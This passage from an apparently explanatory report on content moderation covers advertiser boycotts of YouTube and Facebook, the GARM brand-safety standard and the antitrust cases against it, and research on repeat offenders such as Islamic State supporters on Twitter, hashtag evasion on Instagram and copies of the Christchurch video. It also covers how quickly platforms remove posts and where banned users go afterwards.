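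Creators could ask a person to review the software's decision, but a few months after the boycott YouTube limited appeals to videos that had drawn at least 1,000 views within a week. Channels with more than 10,000 subscribers were exempt. YouTube said it did not want videos that had early traffic, and could therefore earn money, to wait behind videos that hardly anyone watched.

More scandals followed, two of them involving some of YouTube's most prominent creators. In December 2017 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, announced more human review. On 16 January 2018 YouTube announced that a channel would need 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous twelve months to earn any money. The change took effect on 20 February, and YouTube removed existing partners who fell short from its partner program.

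YouTube counts a view after 30 seconds, so a channel could have met the old requirement of 10,000 views with about 83 hours of viewing over any number of years. The new requirement was 48 times as much viewing within a single year. YouTube pointed out that 99% of the channels it was cutting off had made less than $100 in the past year, and 90% had made less than $2.50 in the last month.

Whether a channel passes the new test does not depend on what its videos contain. A small channel about model railways failed, while the famous creators behind the recent scandals passed easily. The rationale was that YouTube's staff could not check millions of tiny channels, and could check more of the rest once these were excluded. But Abou El-Komboz and colleagues stress that most of the people who lost their income had not caused the trouble.

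The rule also kept small creators from earning after its protection for advertisers had loosened. It was meant to keep advertisements off channels that nobody had vetted. In late 2020, less than three years after the rule took effect, YouTube gave itself the option of running advertisements on videos outside the programme, according to the same study, while creators outside it still could not earn.

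### What the new rules did to creators

The boycott and the first wave of demonetisation in spring 2017 were a separate shock from the eligibility rules of early 2018, though it is easy to confuse the two.

In *Content demonetisation and creators' participation*, a paper for a doctoral workshop in Munich, Rasskazova (2026) studies how demonetisation affected creators' activity. She uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period to exclude the effects of anything that happened to both. Affected creators cut their weekly uploads by about 10%, with the fall ranging from 1% to 12% depending on audience size. Between March and October 2017, 3.3% of the creators in her sample became inactive, though some would no doubt have stopped anyway.

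Abou El-Komboz and colleagues study the second shock. A channel with 990 subscribers is probably much like one with 1,010, but after February 2018 only the second could earn money. A regression discontinuity design uses this kind of cutoff as a rough substitute for random assignment. They took 484 German channels with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers, excluded those closest to the 1,000-subscriber cutoff in case their owners had manipulated the count, and compared the two sides over the next six months.

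Creators who lost their place uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month than those who kept it, a very large gap given that the average channel in the sample uploaded 3.2. They also used about 25 fewer distinct keywords a month to describe their videos, against an average of 42, which suggests they covered fewer subjects. The share of viewers' ratings that were likes was 4.8 percentage points lower, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. The two groups had not differed significantly on any of these measures before the rule.

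Most of these creators had been earning almost nothing, so money can hardly explain why they became discouraged. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suggest that being a YouTube partner was a mark of recognition. As evidence, they report that uploads fell among creators who had been on YouTube longer, with no clear fall among newer ones. Their explanation seems plausible, but the sample is small, and dividing it by time on YouTube leaves even fewer creators in each group. About 46% of the channels originally selected had left YouTube by the second count in 2020, and the main analysis covers only those that stayed. The result applies to channels with about 1,000 subscribers and is weak evidence about channels with only fifty.

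Creators could also earn money on Patreon, a website where fans pay them a monthly subscription, so no advertiser has to approve of the content. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube “Adpocalypse”*, use a simple model to work out how a creator would respond to tighter rules on YouTube. The creator divides a fixed amount of effort between the two sites and has no other production costs. Each unit of effort on YouTube brings the same return, while the return on Patreon falls by one with each further unit, because the creator's effort goes first into whatever fans will pay most for.

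The creator should put effort into Patreon until the next bit would earn no more there than on YouTube. As long as some effort goes to each site, the rule is

effort on Patreon = maximum Patreon return − YouTube return

Suppose a creator has 10 units of effort to divide between Patreon and YouTube, the maximum Patreon return is 12, and YouTube returns 8. The creator puts 12 − 8 = 4 units into Patreon and the other 6 into YouTube. If demonetisation cuts the YouTube return to 5, the creator puts 12 − 5 = 7 units into Patreon and 3 into YouTube.

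| Situation | Effort on YouTube | Effort on Patreon | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube returns 8 | 6 | 4 | 88 |
| YouTube returns 5, creator changes nothing | 6 | 4 | 70 |
| YouTube returns 5, creator moves effort | 3 | 7 | 74.5 |

By moving effort, the creator recovers 4.5 of the 18 units of income they would otherwise lose. They are still worse off, so a demonetisation rule has force, but less than if YouTube were the only place to earn.

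To test the prediction, Andres and colleagues followed more than 11,000 video creators on Patreon from August 2017 to August 2018. About 85% had linked to a YouTube channel at some point in that year, and the rest served as the comparison group. After creators learned of the coming change in December 2017, those with a YouTube link published about 8% more on Patreon, relative to the comparison group, in the months when they published anything. Nearly all of the increase was for paying subscribers. Their subscribers rose by about 13% and their Patreon earnings by about 14%.

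The study is best known for its claim that toxic content migrated to Patreon, but the evidence for that claim is thinner. The researchers could not see behind the paywall, so they ran the titles of posts through software that scores text for toxicity. A creator's total score rose by about 9% because creators were posting more, but the average score per post did not change. The researchers also did not measure whether YouTube became less toxic, so the study does not establish that toxic content moved from one site to the other.

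The finding about money looks more reliable. *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere* (Andres, Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues, 2026), a successor study with a matched comparison group, found that the affected creators gained subscribers and subscription income about 9% faster per month. The increase in paid posts was largest among creators whose videos had been most at risk of demonetisation. They kept using YouTube to find an audience and collected their money on Patreon.

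These studies measure how much people published and where. They don't count how many terrorist or racist videos remained on YouTube, or how many people watched them. The boycott clearly changed who got paid, but its effect on what people could find on YouTube is much harder to establish. Kumar argues that YouTube probably promotes videos that make it money more readily than videos that don't, so demonetised videos gradually lose viewers. The incentive is real, but it would affect a demonetised documentary about sexual abuse as much as a terrorist recruitment film.

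### Stop Hate for Profit

The next big boycott aimed to get content removed. In the summer of 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Facebook left up inflammatory posts by President Trump that other platforms treated more strictly. A coalition that included the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, made nine demands concerning hate speech, support for its victims and Facebook's accountability to those victims, which Facebook could not have met by placing advertisements better.

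More than 1,100 advertisers joined the boycott. Hill reports that Facebook's revenue did not fall during it and was over $21 billion for the quarter. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said that Facebook would not change its policies over a threat to a small share of its revenue, and he expected the advertisers to return soon enough.

Facebook's revenue figures support what he said. Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, had told investors in 2019 that the top 100 advertisers brought in less than 20% of revenue. If all 100 had left for a month, Facebook would have lost less than 7% of that quarter's revenue. Some of the biggest spenders stayed, including Procter & Gamble, whose year-long boycott of YouTube many people credited with the changes there. Facebook also sells its ad space by auction, so when one bidder drops out, another usually takes the slot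 at a somewhat lower price.

A figure of $7 billion often comes up in connection with this boycott. Hill, citing a 2020 article by Levy, gives it as the approximate advertising value to Facebook of 200 major corporations that took part, but does not say what period it covers. It cannot be their spending for July, because Facebook earned roughly that much from all its advertisers in a month. It could be their spending for a year, in which case a month's absence would have cost Facebook about $580 million, less than 3% of the quarter's revenue. Whatever period it covers, the figure does not measure what Facebook lost.

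Some participants also withdrew less fully than they appeared to. An activist who worked on advertising told Hill that companies in the campaign "hadn't really stopped advertising through Facebook", and journalists soon asked which of Facebook's other advertising tools the companies were still using.

But Facebook made concessions. It created a senior civil rights position and a team to study bias in its algorithms, released an unflattering civil rights audit, promised an independent audit, and removed groups belonging to the extremist Boogaloo movement. It also committed to warning labels on contentious posts and a ban on Holocaust denial. The campaign's organisers claimed victory.

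It is uncertain how much the boycott contributed to these changes. Facebook was also under pressure from the protests, the coming election and criticism from civil rights groups, and Hill concludes only that the boycott added to the criticism that motivated the changes. The boycott cost Facebook so little that any effect it had probably came from the publicity. A thousand companies saying publicly that they were ashamed to be seen on Facebook is a news story, and the evidence on news coverage suggests that such stories lead platforms to change their rules sooner.

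Giving in to the boycott would have been harder for Facebook than it was for YouTube. YouTube could satisfy its advertisers with placement tools and by ending payments to channels that earned a few dollars a year. Facebook would have had to find and delete far more hate speech to keep a small part of its income.

### GARM and its common standard

Large advertisers had meanwhile begun to press their case more quietly, through an industry alliance. In March 2019 a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch. New Zealand advertisers boycotted the platform and persuaded the World Federation of Advertisers to call on brands worldwide to hold social media companies to account. Later that year the federation launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which brought large advertisers and advertising agencies together with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

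In September 2020 GARM published a common standard for advertising. Its "brand safety floor" described material that should never carry ads. For other sensitive material, a "suitability framework" graded the risk, and each advertiser could choose how much to accept. The subjects included sexual content, weapons, crime, hate speech, terrorism, spam and "debated sensitive social issue". Platforms reported their performance to GARM every year.

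A shared vocabulary lets advertisers compare platforms, which may otherwise each mean something different by "violent content". Advertisers also resented having to trust the platforms' own figures. Hill heard people in the industry complain that Facebook could "grade its own homework".

But the standard also helped Facebook deflect criticism. During the 2020 boycott, the company answered the campaign's demands point by point and cited its work with GARM as proof that it took content seriously. GARM's members had asked for less than the boycott's organisers. Its documents treated hate speech as a risk to brands and did not adopt the campaign's commitment to opposing racism. A company under pressure from both groups could satisfy GARM's members, whose demands were easier to meet, and accurately say that it was cooperating with advertisers.

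Two groups on opposite political sides complained about GARM. Right-wing commentators and sympathetic politicians believed that advertisers were conspiring to deprive them of money. Some took their audiences to sites with looser rules, such as Gab, which had little advertising. Researchers on media and sexuality argued that advertisers' caution does the most harm to sexual minorities, sex educators and journalists who cover grim subjects.

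The second complaint is that GARM's measures of success encouraged platforms to demonetise acceptable content. GARM rated informative sexual content as low risk, so in principle a video about contraception could carry advertising. But it also judged platforms by how often advertisements appeared beside harmful content and how effectively they removed violations. A platform therefore had more to lose by letting through something pornographic, which would lower its score, than by wrongly demonetising the contraception video, which would lose it a few cents. Hill cites Tumblr as a warning. When Tumblr banned adult content to appeal more to advertisers, it wrecked a forum that transgender people and sex workers had relied on, and it lost much of its user base.

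Some also doubted that the platforms fully applied the standard. Facebook and YouTube had millions of advertisers, and a representative of an international advertising association told Hill that its members mattered less to these platforms than to a television channel. So GARM had the same weakness as the boycott, though platforms were more willing to do what it asked.

### How the law turned against joint action by advertisers

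Advertisers had the most influence when they acted together, but doing so exposed them to antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. In March 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, accused GARM and the World Federation of Advertisers of potentially breaking that law by coordinating to cut off income to disfavoured content. By then, many advertisers had left Twitter over Musk's changes, which included deep cuts to its trust and safety staff. In 2024 the company, now called X, sued the federation and several of its members, alleging that they had used GARM to withhold billions of dollars from it. The federation suspended GARM's activities soon afterwards, before any court had ruled on the allegations.

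On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle, in the federal court in Dallas, dismissed X's suit against the advertisers with prejudice, which means that X cannot file it again. She found that X had not shown any harm of the kind antitrust law addresses (Scarcella, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, Reuters). The advertisers had argued that each of them decided for itself, because Musk had dismissed the employees who kept the site suitable for family brands. By the time of the ruling, GARM, which the lawsuit had helped to end, had been inactive for well over a year.

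The government's case went better. In 2025 the advertising company Omnicom Group wanted to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, allowed the merger on conditions finalized that September. Omnicom may not withhold advertising because of a publisher's political or ideological viewpoint unless an individual client expressly tells it to. The FTC reasoned that agencies had coordinated their decisions about which sites to avoid, and that publishers who lose income this way have less to spend on content.

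In April 2026 the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and settled it the same day. They argued that agencies should compete for clients by offering better or cheaper ways to keep advertisements away from bad content. The Commission alleged that, starting in 2018, the agencies had instead agreed on a common minimum standard through GARM and an American trade association so that none had to compete on brand safety. The standard covered "misinformation", a label the Commission said ratings firms such as NewsGuard had used to deprive disfavoured political views of income. The agencies accepted an order barring them from any further agreement on common brand-safety standards, and a federal court approved it. A similar order against Havas followed, which brought all six of the largest agencies under such terms.

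The Commission's case does not depend on X's. X claimed that it had lost advertising revenue, whereas the Commission was concerned with competition among agencies for advertisers' business. Still, Judge Boyle wrote that a conspiracy of the kind X described could not support an antitrust claim at all. The agencies settled, so no court has tested the Commission's claims at trial. To file such a complaint, the Commission needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law.

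The fullest criticism is *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, which Public Knowledge, an advocacy group in Washington, published when the Commission first proposed the order in 2025. It disputes the premise that agencies decide where advertisements go. Under the industry's standard contract, the advertiser sets the limits in writing and the agency only recommends, so tens of thousands of separate companies make these choices. The group also found little evidence of collusion. The Commission had relied on reports led by Jordan and on Musk's legal complaints, neither of which contained a serious economic analysis. The Commission had also neglected the ordinary risks of merging two giant agencies, such as higher fees.

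Part of this criticism is stronger than the rest. An advertiser can refuse any site, and the order preserves that right. But GARM did publish a shared minimum standard, its members included big agencies, and an advertiser that relies on its agency's recommendations may never think to ask for a different one. Researchers who worried about the effect on sex education and war reporting had also objected to a few companies deciding what could earn money online, though they are unlikely to have chosen this remedy. The Commission has not shown publicly that the shared standard made brand safety worse or more expensive for the advertisers who were paying for it.

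Public Knowledge expects the main effect to be caution. Omnicom may still apply a list of sites to avoid, but only if a particular client tells it to. For four years, it must also tell the Commission how often each publisher appears on clients' lists drawn up on political grounds. A company can keep its advertisements away from neo-Nazis, but it has to work out for itself which sites those are, and politicians who disagree with its choices may take notice.

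## Enforcement against offenders who adapt and return

A fraudster who loses an account opens another, whereas advertisers stop complaining once a platform gives them what they want. People in trust and safety often call this cycle of enforcement whack-a-mole: the platform finds and removes a bad account, the owner comes back with a new name or new wording, and the platform has to find them again.

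An offender who returns after a ban can be harder to find than he was the first time. If a scammer who advertises a flat that doesn't exist lost his account because he reused old photographs, he will find new ones. But he still needs a way to reach tenants and a bank account to receive their deposits, and both take longer to replace than a username.

### Why removal totals mislead

A count of removals can mislead. Suppose 10,000 bad accounts appear on a platform every day and each survives for ten days, so that 100,000 (10,000 × 10) are live at any moment. If the platform cuts survival to two days, only 20,000 are live. Yet in the long run it still removes 10,000 a day, because it can't remove more accounts than appear.

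Removals do rise temporarily while the platform clears the 80,000 accounts it would previously have left up for longer. A company that publishes its figures during those weeks can report a record number of removals. In the next report, removals will be back at their old level, even though users now encounter only a fifth as many bad accounts as before.

Real totals have the same problem. Twitter suspended 299,649 accounts for promoting terrorism in the first half of 2017, 20% fewer than in the previous six months, according to company figures that Conway and colleagues quote in *Disrupting Daesh*. Suspensions may have fallen because fewer supporters of terrorism were trying to use Twitter or because Twitter was catching fewer of them. Twitter also reported that it had stopped about three quarters of these accounts before their first tweet, yet each of them counts the same in the total as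 an account that recruited fighters for a year.

Faster removal matters to the offender as well as to the people who see the posts. Someone who is in it for the money has a reason to give up when

income per day × days of survival < cost of a new account

Suppose a new account costs a spammer $2, including the time to set it up, and brings in 50 cents a day. The account pays for itself after four days. If accounts last ten days, he makes $3 on each. If the platform halves that to five days, he still makes 50 cents, so he keeps coming back. At two days, he loses $1 on each account. The platform could also make ten-day accounts unprofitable by raising the cost of a new account above $5, for instance by requiring a phone number that he has to buy. Spammers have different costs and incomes, so each improvement drives out some of them.

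Propagandists want an audience more than money, and an audience takes time to build. For example, an account that gains ten followers a day and sends all of them one post a day would get 550 views over ten days. If the platform removes each account after two days and the owner immediately opens a new one, he gets 30 views from each of five accounts, or 150 in total. That is almost three quarters fewer views for the same number of posts.

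### Islamic State supporters on Twitter

Researchers tracked a similar case involving Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that proclaimed a caliphate in June 2014. Late that year, its supporters ran between 46,000 and 90,000 Twitter accounts. They were easy to find, partly because Twitter recommended more of them to anyone who followed one. In a sample of 20,000 of these accounts, Twitter suspended only 678 in five months.

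Twitter suspensions had increased considerably by the summer of 2015, when Berger and Perez studied English-speaking Islamic State supporters for *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (2016). They used the supporters' own list of accounts. A user known as Baqiya Shoutout (*baqiya* is Arabic for "remaining") publicised the new accounts of people who had returned after a suspension, so that their old followers could find them. The list held more than 1,000 accounts for most of the daily monitoring period, which ran from late August to late September.

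In those weeks Twitter removed about 1.8% of the list per day, a rate that would eliminate about 42% of the accounts within a month. The true figure was higher, since Twitter sometimes suspended an account between two of the researchers' daily checks. The network stopped growing but did not collapse. Between June and October, average followers per account ranged from 327 to 480, declining over time and levelling out at around 350. The average number of tweets a day fell from about 14.5 in June to 5.5 by the end of the study.

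Berger and Perez studied the four users who had returned under the same name most often, to test the view of some IS supporters and some people who worked in counterterrorism that suspensions were futile because anyone could open a new account. All four lost followers and tweeted less over the period. Two stayed online for several days after a return without getting close to their earlier numbers, so the loss outlasted the suspension. Four people are a small sample, and without a comparison group it is hard to exclude other causes, such as declining enthusiasm for IS, but these four were the people most determined to come back.

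Suspended users had plenty of help getting new accounts. Supporters took over abandoned accounts, and one self-described hacker claimed to have 52,000 to give away. Others found a way around Twitter's demand for a verified email address or phone number, though that method no longer worked when the researchers tried it in January 2016. These methods made an account easy to replace but did much less to replace its followers. The user Baqiya Shoutout seems to have understood this, and advised others in writing to worry about rebuilding their networks rather than how easily they could get back online.

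A returning user has to be recognisable to rebuild a network, which also makes them easier to catch. Opponents of IS began searching for the phrase "Baqiya Shoutout" and reporting the accounts that used it. Supporters who wanted to keep their accounts hid their allegiance, which made it difficult to run a public movement. By April 2017, most pro-IS accounts had a default or innocuous picture, and many had a meaningless string of letters and numbers for a name.

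From February to April 2017, Conway and colleagues tracked 722 pro-IS accounts, which they believed were nearly all such accounts with at least one follower. They compared these with 451 accounts supporting other jihadist groups, including the Taliban and al-Shabaab.

| | Pro-IS accounts | Other jihadist accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended within 5 days of creation | More than 25% | Less than 1% |
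| Suspended within 70 days of creation | About 65% | Less than 20% |

The median pro-IS account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in 2014. Other jihadists' accounts had about thirteen times as many followers as the IS supporters' accounts. The other jihadists' accounts were a convenience sample, so their exact figures are less reliable, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap suggests that Twitter could have suspended the other groups' supporters sooner and had put its effort into the group that governments and newspapers were talking about.

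The timing of enforcement also followed the news. After IS attacked Paris in November 2015, Twitter suspended many more IS supporters' accounts for some weeks, mostly those in French and Arabic, and then suspensions slowed somewhat. In January 2016 more than 2,000 accounts were still supporting IS in English, down from about 2,500 in October. The larger decline came from suspensions that continued through 2016. Twitter said it removed an average of 40,000 IS-related accounts a month from mid-February to mid-July.

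Suspensions did not stop IS from using Twitter to share links to its propaganda. On Monday 3 April 2017 it released its daily propaganda on various websites, and Conway and colleagues found 153 Twitter accounts sharing links to it. Fifty were throwaway accounts created that evening for this purpose. By the end of Tuesday, 35% of the 153 accounts and 24% of the throwaways were still active. Twitter's staff and software had acted fast, but as these accounts disappeared, supporters were opening a similar number to distribute the next day's material. Links are mostly useful within a day of being posted and don't need loyal followers, so an account was worth creating even if it lasted only a day.

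The linked material was spread over 39 outside sites and a server that IS ran. When the researchers checked on 12 April, 72% of the links from early February were dead, the same share as for links from the previous week, even though moderators had had two months longer to find the older ones. Sites seem to have removed propaganda within days or hardly at all, as one would expect if they only looked for it while it was new.

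### Changing the words

People who evade a word filter have an easier task than the IS supporters did. In February 2012 the *Huffington Post* published an exposé of blogs that encouraged eating disorders, and Instagram stopped returning search results for some of the hashtags involved. Users added or swapped a letter and could find each other again. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts and found that the altered spellings became more complex over time. Posts with the altered tags also attracted more participation than posts with the original ones, and their other tags referred to self-harm more often.

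*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) tracked the spellings through more than two million Instagram posts. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most distant spellings as they joined. Instagram had never blocked these people, and they were learning the evasion as part of joining the community, whereas a returning offender usually tries to get back to where they were before. It is hard to know how much of the change was evasion by then and how much was fashion.

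Respelling a banned word takes no effort, so any benefit is enough to keep people posting. A longer list of banned words won't change that, and it may teach users to do without words entirely. Ysabel Gerrard's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who had stopped adding hashtags or other textual clues to posts about eating disorders. A professional interviewed for *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps* described reporting a TikTok account devoted to videos of a severely underweight woman checking her body, where viewers asked for diet tips in the comments. TikTok replied that the account broke no rule because its owner had never mentioned an eating disorder.

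Even when a word filter fails, the moderation around it may still help. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. People sought support in similar ways on all three, but the platforms with weaker moderation, such as Twitter, allowed echo chambers that amplified praise for anorexia. The platforms also differ in other ways, so moderation may not fully explain the result.

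Removing individual posts may not change how the people who wrote them behave. *The economics of Twitter moderation* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) includes the abstract of a study that used field experiments on Twitter, in which an economist reported a random selection of posts that broke the rule against hateful conduct. The reports made Twitter more likely to remove the posts, but did not change how active the offenders were or how likely they were to post hate again. However, the people whom the posts had attacked became more active on Twitter. Judging removals only by whether offenders stop would miss this benefit.

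### Copies of the Christchurch video

The livestream of the Christchurch mosque attack led advertisers to organise, and it also tested hash matching. The conditions were in some ways favourable, because everybody agreed that the video should come down and the platforms knew exactly what they were looking for.

An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. To catch edited copies, platforms use perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that stay similar when two pictures look similar. A platform treats two files as copies if their hashes differ by less than a set amount. Raising that amount catches more disguised copies, but it also catches more legitimate videos, such as a news report that shows a few harmless seconds of the original.

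According to Facebook, the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and the original video had about 4,000 by the time the company removed it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, when the video was already circulating elsewhere. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies and said it had blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, which means up to 300,000 appeared on the site. People had cropped the video or filmed it playing on a screen, and Facebook eventually identified more than 800 visually distinct versions.

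The company had claimed a similar success rate before the attack. In November 2017 it said that once it knew of a piece of terrorist material, it removed 83% of later copies within an hour of upload. Neither percentage measures how many people watched the remaining copies. The totals show that hash matching can stop most copies of a known file, but that a determined crowd can still get many through. Hash matching could not stop the original video because it was new, so no database held its fingerprint.

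### State campaigns

Governments that run fake accounts are especially hard to discourage. The Honduran network that Sophie Zhang reported was back within two weeks of its removal. In September 2022, Meta announced that it had disrupted Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates the websites of real newspapers. Two years later, the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that it said the Russian government had used for the campaign.

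Government operations are less likely than spammers to give up when they lose accounts. A spammer has to earn back the price of each account, while a government pays its staff from a budget, and they may care more about showing activity to their superiors than about reaching readers. Removing accounts can still shrink the audience, but the operation will probably continue until the government loses interest.

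### How much harm comes before removal

Even permanent removal of a post can come too late. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) studied this on Facebook around 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. It used data on the public posts of 2,551 American news publishers and influencers. Daily checks of which posts still existed showed that 10,811 had disappeared.

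They then estimated how many likes, shares and comments each post would have received if it had stayed up, based on surviving posts from the same page. They subtracted the engagement the post had already received to get the engagement that its removal prevented. When they tested the method on posts that had stayed up, the estimated total was within 5% of the actual total.

| Period | Posts removed per day | Share of expected engagement prevented |
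|---|---|---|
| 14 December to 3 January | 183 | 21.2% |
| 4 to 11 January | 146 | 25.8% |
| 12 to 15 January | 575 | 14.9% |

In the first period, half of the removed posts had stayed up for at least 21 hours. That is slow, because most Facebook posts get at least 80% of their engagement within a day. Only 61 of the removed posts had gone viral, but they accounted for 45% of all engagement with removed posts and stayed up slightly longer than the others.

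On 11 January Facebook announced that it would remove posts containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of people who claimed that Trump had won the election. Removals roughly tripled compared with December, so the company could truthfully have told journalists that week that enforcement had risen steeply, but the removals had less effect. Nearly half of the posts that disappeared from 12 January onwards were more than 30 hours old, and removing those prevented only 0.6% of their expected engagement.

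The study covers only posts that Facebook let through, and Facebook claims to delete up to 90% of violations before anyone is likely to see them. The researchers could not always tell whether Facebook or the publisher had removed a post, although the pattern of removals suggests it was mostly Facebook. News publishers are also unusually hard to moderate because their posts reach large audiences quickly and a wrong removal would be embarrassing.

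Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, are more optimistic about late removal. They model harmful posts the way seismologists model aftershocks, using a self-exciting point process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. A harmful post can provoke others, such as replies and imitations, which they call its offspring. The post's half-life is the time by which half of its offspring have appeared.

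A simplified version shows why late removal can still be worthwhile. Let n be the average number of direct offspring of a harmful post, with n below 1 so that the chain eventually dies out. Counting the offspring of offspring, a post leads to n + n² + n³ and so on, or n/(1 − n) further posts. If the platform removes every harmful post after a delay of d half-lives, each one has time for only

m = n(1 − 2⁻ᵈ)

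direct offspring, and the total falls to m/(1 − m). With n at 0.9, a post leads to nine others if nobody intervenes. Removal after one half-life reduces n to 0.45 and the nine to 0.8.

| Delay before removal | Harm avoided if n = 0.5 | Harm avoided if n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One half-life | 67% | 91% |
| Two half-lives | 40% | 77% |
| Five half-lives | 6% | 24% |

Late removal helps most with the posts that provoke the most imitation, because small reductions accumulate along a long chain of posts. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schneider and Rizoiu estimated that removing a post even after 24 hours could reduce its harmful offspring by up to half. This doesn't contradict the Facebook study, which counted reactions to the removed post and ignored further posts it inspired. But half is the upper limit of the estimate, and the benefit depends on removing the offspring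 as well as the original.

Real delays are often much longer than a day. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the time from posting to removal in more than 500,000 cases from 2024 where Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat removed content they had classed as illegal. The data came from a public database where platforms must record their moderation decisions under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The typical delay ranged from several days to weeks, and some content stayed up for as long as a year.

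The researchers then simulated how illegal posts would spread among about 10,000 accounts whose connections came from Twitter. Removing the posts within hours greatly reduced how many people saw them, but removing them after a couple of weeks made almost no difference. The simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, which will be wrong for many kinds of illegal post. The records cover under 1% of moderation decisions because platforms usually cite their own terms instead of the law. The researchers warn that a strict deadline would encourage hasty mistakes. Germany once required platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, but the Digital Services Act requires them only to act "expeditiously".

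A platform could also slow the spread of new posts. The Facebook study suggests recommending them more gradually, or having a person first check the few that software predicts will go viral. Either would give moderators more time to act, but would also delay harmless news, and a platform that earns its money from engagement has little reason to do it voluntarily. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) examines the related theory that a platform's design can undermine its own removals, in this case of vaccine misinformation.

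### Where banned users go

Many IS supporters who left Twitter went to Telegram, a messaging app that introduced public broadcast channels in September 2015. IS had a channel within four days. Its official Arabic channel had more than 16,000 followers that November, when Telegram began blocking IS channels after the Paris attacks. Supporters then moved to groups that outsiders could not find by searching.

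IS supporters themselves considered Telegram a step down from Twitter and Facebook. One wrote that few members of the public would follow a Telegram channel, whose readers already agreed or had come to report it, and urged people to return to the larger platforms. A web forum that supporters promoted as a counter-offensive did even worse. It had 95 members when they announced it in December 2015, gained seven more in three weeks and appeared to be offline by February.

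Conway and colleagues note that the smaller Telegram community may have been more committed, since the owners of its groups decided who could join. Alexander, who studied English-language sympathisers on Twitter in *Digital Decay?* (2017), also warned against overstating what suspensions had achieved. The move to encrypted apps may also hinder counterterrorism work, according to *Twitter Succeeds In Pushing Out Islamic State Supporters* (2017), George Washington University's announcement of her results, so a ban that protects casual readers can make policing harder.

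Studies of other groups report similarly mixed results. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities from Reddit to their own websites. One consisted of Trump supporters and the other of incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the Trump supporters' posts showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

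Both results can be true even if nobody becomes more extreme. Suppose a community has 900 casual members, whose posts are toxic 1% of the time, and 100 committed members, whose posts are toxic 10% of the time. If everyone posts once a day, 19 of the 1,000 daily posts are toxic. After a ban, 90 people from each group make the effort to move to a new site. The new site has about 10 toxic posts a day, roughly half as many as before, but they make up 5.5% of all posts instead of 1.9%. A researcher who counts toxic posts would report an improvement, while one who measures the average post would report radicalisation. Members may also become more extreme once most of the milder people have gone.

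Results also depend on what banned people can use instead. After the Capitol riot, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, and the site was offline for over a month. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) studied its users in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*. The closure raised active Parler users' daily chance of visiting another fringe site by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total use of fringe sites, including Parler, did not fall. They could easily switch to Gab and Rumble, which offered much the same thing.

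Removing leaders while leaving their audience in place had a better result. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023), who worked at Meta, examined six occasions when Facebook removed known members of hate organisations. They found that, on average, the organisations' followers then saw and produced less hateful content. Those closest to the leaders reacted angrily at first, but they too became less engaged over time. The followers had lost their organisers but still had friends, relatives and football clubs on Facebook, so they had less reason to leave. The study measured behaviour only on Facebook, and Meta had an interest in the result, though only Meta had the data.

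Johnson, Leahy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology* why banning hate groups from one platform may not reduce hate overall. They mapped links between hate groups on several networks, including Facebook and its Russian counterpart VKontakte. When one platform bans a group, members can follow existing links to allies elsewhere and regroup. In their mathematical model, a platform acting alone can make matters worse by concentrating people where nobody moderates them. Because this result comes from a model, it is weaker evidence than a count of what banned people did.

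Displacement therefore sets some offenders back and barely affects others. YouTube creators could keep their audience on YouTube and collect money on Patreon. IS supporters lost the public they wanted to convert, while Parler's users found another site with much the same people. Someone banned by an AI developer can turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

### When repeated enforcement works

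Repeated removal works best against people who lose something with each account that they can't quickly replace. IS supporters needed followers who could recognise them, and they lost those followers each time Twitter removed their accounts. Removal works badly against people who only need to post a link or spell a word differently. To discourage them, a platform has to recognise more than the account or the word, such as the person behind several accounts or the website their links all lead to.

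How quickly a platform needs to act depends on the kind of harm. Two days is fast enough to stop an account from building a following, but far too slow for a news post that reaches most of its readers by the first evening. Platforms need to block copies of a known video before they are published. A single target for all removals, such as 24 hours, would be too lenient for the news post and the video, and needlessly strict for the account.

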